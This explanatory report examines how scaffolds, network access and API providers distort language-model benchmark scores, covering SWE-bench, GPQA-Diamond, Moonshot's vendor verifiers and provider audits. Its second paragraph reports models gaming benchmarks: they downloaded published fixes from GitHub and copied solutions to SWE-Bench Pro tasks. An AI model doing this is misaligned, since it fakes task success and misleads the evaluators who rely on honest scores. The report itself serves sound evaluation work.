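For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time, after using more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.

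Internet access can distort scores more than any of these settings. DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts in Liu and Han's early runs, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks in the earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are 16% of that version's 731 tasks, so "moderate" is a fair description only when the environment works and is closed to the internet.

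### A standard scaffold or a leading product?

The Epoch AI post recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best AI systems can do. Tuning a scaffold for each model would make comparisons difficult, and the evaluator could optimise for the benchmark.

A standard scaffold keeps the software constant across models but may suit some better than others. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem by giving models a shell and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, since other developers often adopt these formats. A simple scaffold can be enough on a familiar benchmark. In September 2026, for example, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent.

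On harder tasks, a restrictive setup can hide what a model can do. Brand's example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the model must discover. The official test allows no scaffold, and one model scored 0% on it. Someone then ran the model in Codex, told it to continue until it found the solution, and it solved 61% of the public problems. That run took more than 12 hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so it used much more computing than the official test, as well as a scaffold.

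Evaluators need extra engineering to run products as scaffolds, and the software changes quickly. Liu and Han cite research that found more than two releases a day for popular scaffolds. Running each company's model in its own product also ranks combinations of model and scaffold, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model. The choice of product can also affect the price more than the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success.

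Zhang and colleagues accept either approach if evaluators disclose the scaffold, and propose a "Harness Card" for this. It has seven headings:

- **Execution:** the environment, network access, and limits on time and steps.
- **Tools:** the available tools, their descriptions and the format of error messages.
- **Context:** the maximum length of the history and the method for shortening it.
- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop and the rules for stopping and retrying.
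- **Observability:** the logs and other records that the scaffold keeps.
- **Verification:** any checks of the model's work before it submits.
- **Governance:** permissions and points at which a human must approve an action.

A card would have shown whether the three Kimi evaluations differed in more than their scaffold, but not how many points each difference was worth. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in at least two scaffolds while keeping everything else constant. Evaluators would also need reruns like Liu and Han's to separate real differences from noise.

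Epoch's own SWE-bench results show why the record has to include the version. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its setup, which changed the scaffold, environments and token limits. It retested key models, and their scores improved significantly. Because Epoch changed all three at once, the improvement cannot be credited to the scaffold alone. Its default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so that readers do not mistake the upgrade for progress in the models. In the changelog, Epoch also records smaller updates, such as adding Claude Code and Codex on 13 February, and states whether it expects them to affect existing scores. Epoch now labels the benchmark itself "Flawed", which changing the scaffold cannot fix.

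## How much does the API provider change the score?

In their post for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain tested whether an open-weight model's score depends on which company hosts it, and every model they tested scored differently across providers. They ran GPQA-Diamond on gpt-oss-120b at all three levels of reasoning effort, and on GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905. They changed only the provider and averaged each score over four runs. When a request returned an error, they retried it up to three times and marked the question wrong if it still failed. They also ran the online-shop part of tau-bench with GLM-4.6 as both the service agent and the customer, using the same provider for both roles.

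GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had very different GPQA-Diamond scores depending on the provider. The Decoder describes a chart of its scores at 15 providers, in which Together and Fireworks' own API reached about 80% while Mancer and AtlasCloud stayed below 40%. A single run at 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance cannot explain a 40-point gap. Brand and Denain found several faults behind the low scores.

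| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The provider rejects requests because too many have arrived (a rate limit) | Mainly GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter: Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| The answer is empty or stops before the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real token limit is lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras |
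| No answer arrives within ten minutes | A few responses |
| The model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit | Rare |
| The reasoning effort setting gets lost | gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter |

Fireworks had these problems only through OpenRouter, and its own API was among the best. Some of the problems may therefore come from the connection between an aggregator and a provider.

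The Bedrock fault was harder to notice because it produced no error message. Amazon's service did not receive the correct setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Brand said in his 2026 talk that users who asked for high effort got medium, and that the companies have since fixed these bugs.

Brand and Denain also left out Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras because their token limits were too low for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly. An evaluator who overlooked such a limit would have blamed the model for the cut-off answers.

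### Failed requests or worse answers?

Because failed requests count as wrong answers in this experiment, a low score can mean two things. If a share e of the requests fails and the model answers a share a of the remaining questions correctly, the score is

(1 − e) × a.

A model that would otherwise score 80% scores 40% if half its requests fail, even if the answers it returns are as good as with any other provider. Worse answers alone could also lower the score to 40%, but they would have to be much worse, because blind guessing scores 25% and the drop would remove almost three quarters of the model's lead over guessing. Failed requests are the more likely explanation for the lowest scores in the GLM-4.6 chart, since Mancer and AtlasCloud both returned empty or cut-off answers, and Mancer also had rate limits.

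Retries should reduce e. If each attempt failed independently with probability f, all four would fail with probability f⁴, and half the questions would be lost only if f were about 0.84. But a provider that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded a few seconds later, so retries help less than this calculation suggests. Cut-off answers, by contrast, occur on the questions where the model reasons longest. These are probably harder than average, so the model would have got some of them wrong anyway.

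Brand and Denain think it makes sense to count errors this way in a test of providers. But for scores on its benchmarking hub, Epoch first makes sure that no errors remain, "except in pathological cases". The 40-point spread is therefore a poor estimate of how much published scores differ, though it does show how much work an evaluator might have to do to fix errors.

Evaluators can fix only the errors that their software detects. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. They found that providers often reported success while returning an empty reply, or an error message instead of an answer. Software that retries only after an error code would pass these replies on for scoring. Several of the authors work for the team behind AI Ping, the routing service that supplied their data, so they have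 a commercial interest in differences between providers.

Small failure rates matter more in agentic benchmarks. If a conversation needs n requests, each request fails with probability e, and any failure ends the conversation, the chance of finishing is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 20 requests and a 2% failure rate, only about two thirds of conversations would finish. Retries can prevent much of this loss, but an evaluator has to build them into the scaffold.

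### Why new models suffer most

Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Brand and Denain say new models often come with bugs that providers fix over time, but evaluators want to publish scores as soon as possible. Two models are weak evidence that providers generally serve newer models worse, though other cases fit the pattern.

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the evaluator Artificial Analysis compared the model's scores across providers. Six providers scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, the software developer Simon Willison reported. He noted that most of the top six seemed to use the latest version of the inference engine vLLM. CompactifAI came last with 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its score is little evidence of how well others hosted the original.

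A debugging case shows how an inference engine can weaken a model without causing an obvious failure. On a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls from Kimi K2. An engineer ran the same model on vLLM and got 218, although all but three requests returned a response. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the difference to three bugs:

- The chat template needed an instruction to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template code explicitly declared, and this one was missing from the declaration. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying.
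- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template then wrote the code for that list into the prompt.
- Kimi K2 should label a tool call in a form such as "functions.search:2". It sometimes wrote "search:2" after seeing similar labels in the conversation, and vLLM's parser then discarded the whole call.

Moonshot's API avoided the last problem by correcting old labels before the model saw them. After the fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. In some of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that was not listed in the request. Moonshot prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to the available tools, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Software that the developer has not released with the model can therefore raise the score from a first-party API.

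### Moonshot's verifiers

The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test the company created after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls at other providers. It compares each provider's responses with those from Moonshot's own API in two ways. One is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other is how often the provider and Moonshot's API agree on when to call a tool, expressed as

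F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025:

| Provider | Tool calls | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 84% on average in repeat runs |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
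| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Even repeated runs on Moonshot's own API matched only 84% of the time by this measure, because the model's output is partly random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Together called tools at the right times but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Groq got the format right but was less reliable about when to call tools.

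AtlasCloud, Baseten, Together and Volc each had valid formats in 72% to 73% of their calls. When Moonshot tested the open-source engines, it got 73% with SGLang and 76% with vLLM. The similar figures suggest the four providers ran an ordinary engine without a component like the Enforcer. Moonshot recommends that providers force the output into the correct format.

The results for Kimi K2 Thinking varied too. None of the tool calls from Fireworks were invalid, compared with 17% of those from Chutes. The model also called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 responses from Chutes, compared with 1,958 from Moonshot. The verifier doesn't measure how much such faults lower benchmark scores. Moonshot competes with these providers in selling access to its models, but it has published the code and half of the test requests. EvalScope's *K2 verifier* lets others run the comparison in an evaluation library.

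In 2026, Moonshot replaced this test with the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The new verifier first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then runs two image benchmarks, a mathematics test with long answers, the tool-call test and SWE-bench. The mathematics test is meant to catch memory bugs and compression damage that short answers would not reveal. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

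Moonshot built it after users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling parameters, so Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Others came from the API providers. On one benchmark, Moonshot saw a stark difference between scores from its own API and a third party's, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

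### Reasoning lost between turns

Moonshot's API also checks that each request contains the model's earlier reasoning. If a scaffold sends back only the tool calls and their results, the model has to work out its plan again at every step.

Whether the model's earlier reasoning is kept or discarded explains the largest interface effect in the Epoch AI post, a 23-point difference on tau-bench. Brand and Denain write that MiniMax measured this difference between its own API and the standard Chat Completions API. But MiniMax's post about its model M2 (2025) compares runs that keep the earlier reasoning with runs that discard it, and it uses Tau², a later version of tau-bench. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller: 12.6 points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, 7.8 on GAIA and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

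MiniMax attributes the loss to the standard Chat Completions API, which has no way to send reasoning back. But MiniMax's own OpenAI-compatible API adds a field for it, so an evaluator can keep the Chat Completions format and avoid the loss. In the post, MiniMax recommends its own API and gives no margins of error. Its later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), again finds consistent gains from keeping the reasoning and describes them as particularly large for web research and software engineering. That seems inconsistent with the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

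OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, can also preserve reasoning from turn to turn. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench in internal tests with the same prompt and setup. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that OpenAI's models need a special interface because the company keeps their reasoning secret, so a user of Chat Completions never receives it and can't send it back.

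The effect can be much larger in a long game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The official scaffold deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the reasoning contributed on its own. OpenAI was also testing its own model.

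Epoch AI's FAQ still says that Epoch uses the Chat Completions API for OpenAI models. This hardly matters for GPQA-Diamond, where the model answers in one turn and has no earlier reasoning to lose. On agentic benchmarks, it could lower the scores of OpenAI's models, and some models can no longer be tested this way. According to OpenAI's *Deployment checklist*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through the Responses API. Either Epoch uses another interface for tool-based tests of those two models, or the FAQ is out of date.

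### What audits found in 2026

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares providers with its own installation of each model. It tests tool calls, difficult academic questions and the use of long documents. The results differed a great deal between models:

- With GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest token limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions.
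- With gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same effort setting.
- With DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own API scored slightly above it.

This is better evidence than the Epoch experiment that providers can give worse answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes 3 to 25 repeats per test, confidence intervals for both the provider and the reference, and the longest output each provider allows. But Artificial Analysis chose questions that reveal differences between providers, so the gaps would probably be smaller on a full benchmark. Providers can also change their software at any time, so each result is dated.

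A provider might even serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested for this by asking models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". Models have characteristic answers, and 40 answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, each offering one of 13 open-weight models, and the answers from 92 matched the advertised model.

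One of the other four endpoints offered Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. Its responses identified the model as Gemma, and OpenRouter billed exactly the number of tokens Gemma would use. The provider replied that it was serving the official Llama release. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the endpoint on the day of the audit, four out of ten requests for Maverick went to this one. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Another endpoint probably served Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off, and the other two cases remain unresolved.

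Providers therefore seem to rarely substitute a different model, but the same model may still score differently across providers. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 of the 15 endpoints produced reasoning on almost every request, three never did, and one did 38% of the time. Parikh used the default settings, so an evaluator who explicitly requests reasoning might get more consistent results. Parikh also cites research that found 44% of 75 endpoints deviated from the official chat template, some because the provider had added its own system prompt.

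### How evaluators can check a provider

Brand and Denain recommend that evaluators try to reproduce a known score through a provider before trusting that provider with new tests. They say this is slow and expensive, and one of the main reasons evaluations of open-weight models take so long.

A rerun of GLM-4.6 at Chutes shows that the details of the request also matter. In *Chutes GLM-4.6 GPQA Diamond*, the GitHub user jondurbin (2025) reported a score of 81.0% on the company's behalf, which matches Z.ai's figure. The run took almost 24 hours and used Z.ai's own evaluation code with streaming, which delivers the answer piece by piece. Chutes allowed 65,536 tokens for streamed answers but only 8,192 for others, so an evaluator who did not stream could have cut off the model's reasoning and got a much lower score from the same provider.

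If an evaluator checks a provider by changing settings until the result matches the developer's score, the result is no longer independent, and any exaggeration in that score will go unnoticed. The developer's own API is a better reference because the evaluator can run both APIs with identical settings. It is still imperfect because it may include extra software, such as Moonshot's Enforcer.

If a first-party API has weak data security, an evaluator can avoid sending it secret test questions by first running a public benchmark on both that API and a third-party provider. If the scores agree, the evaluator can send the secret questions only to the third-party provider. The public benchmark should resemble the private one, because a provider that handles GPQA-Diamond well may still mishandle tool calls.

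Evaluators can also host the model themselves, as Artificial Analysis does for its reference. This keeps the questions private and the software fixed, but it requires expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis runs gpt-oss-120b on eight Nvidia B200 processors and the larger Muse Spark Open on 16 GB200s. Evaluators who can't afford this can use the GPQA-Diamond results OpenRouter now publishes for individual providers to help choose one. They should then keep that provider for the whole run so that OpenRouter doesn't switch partway through.
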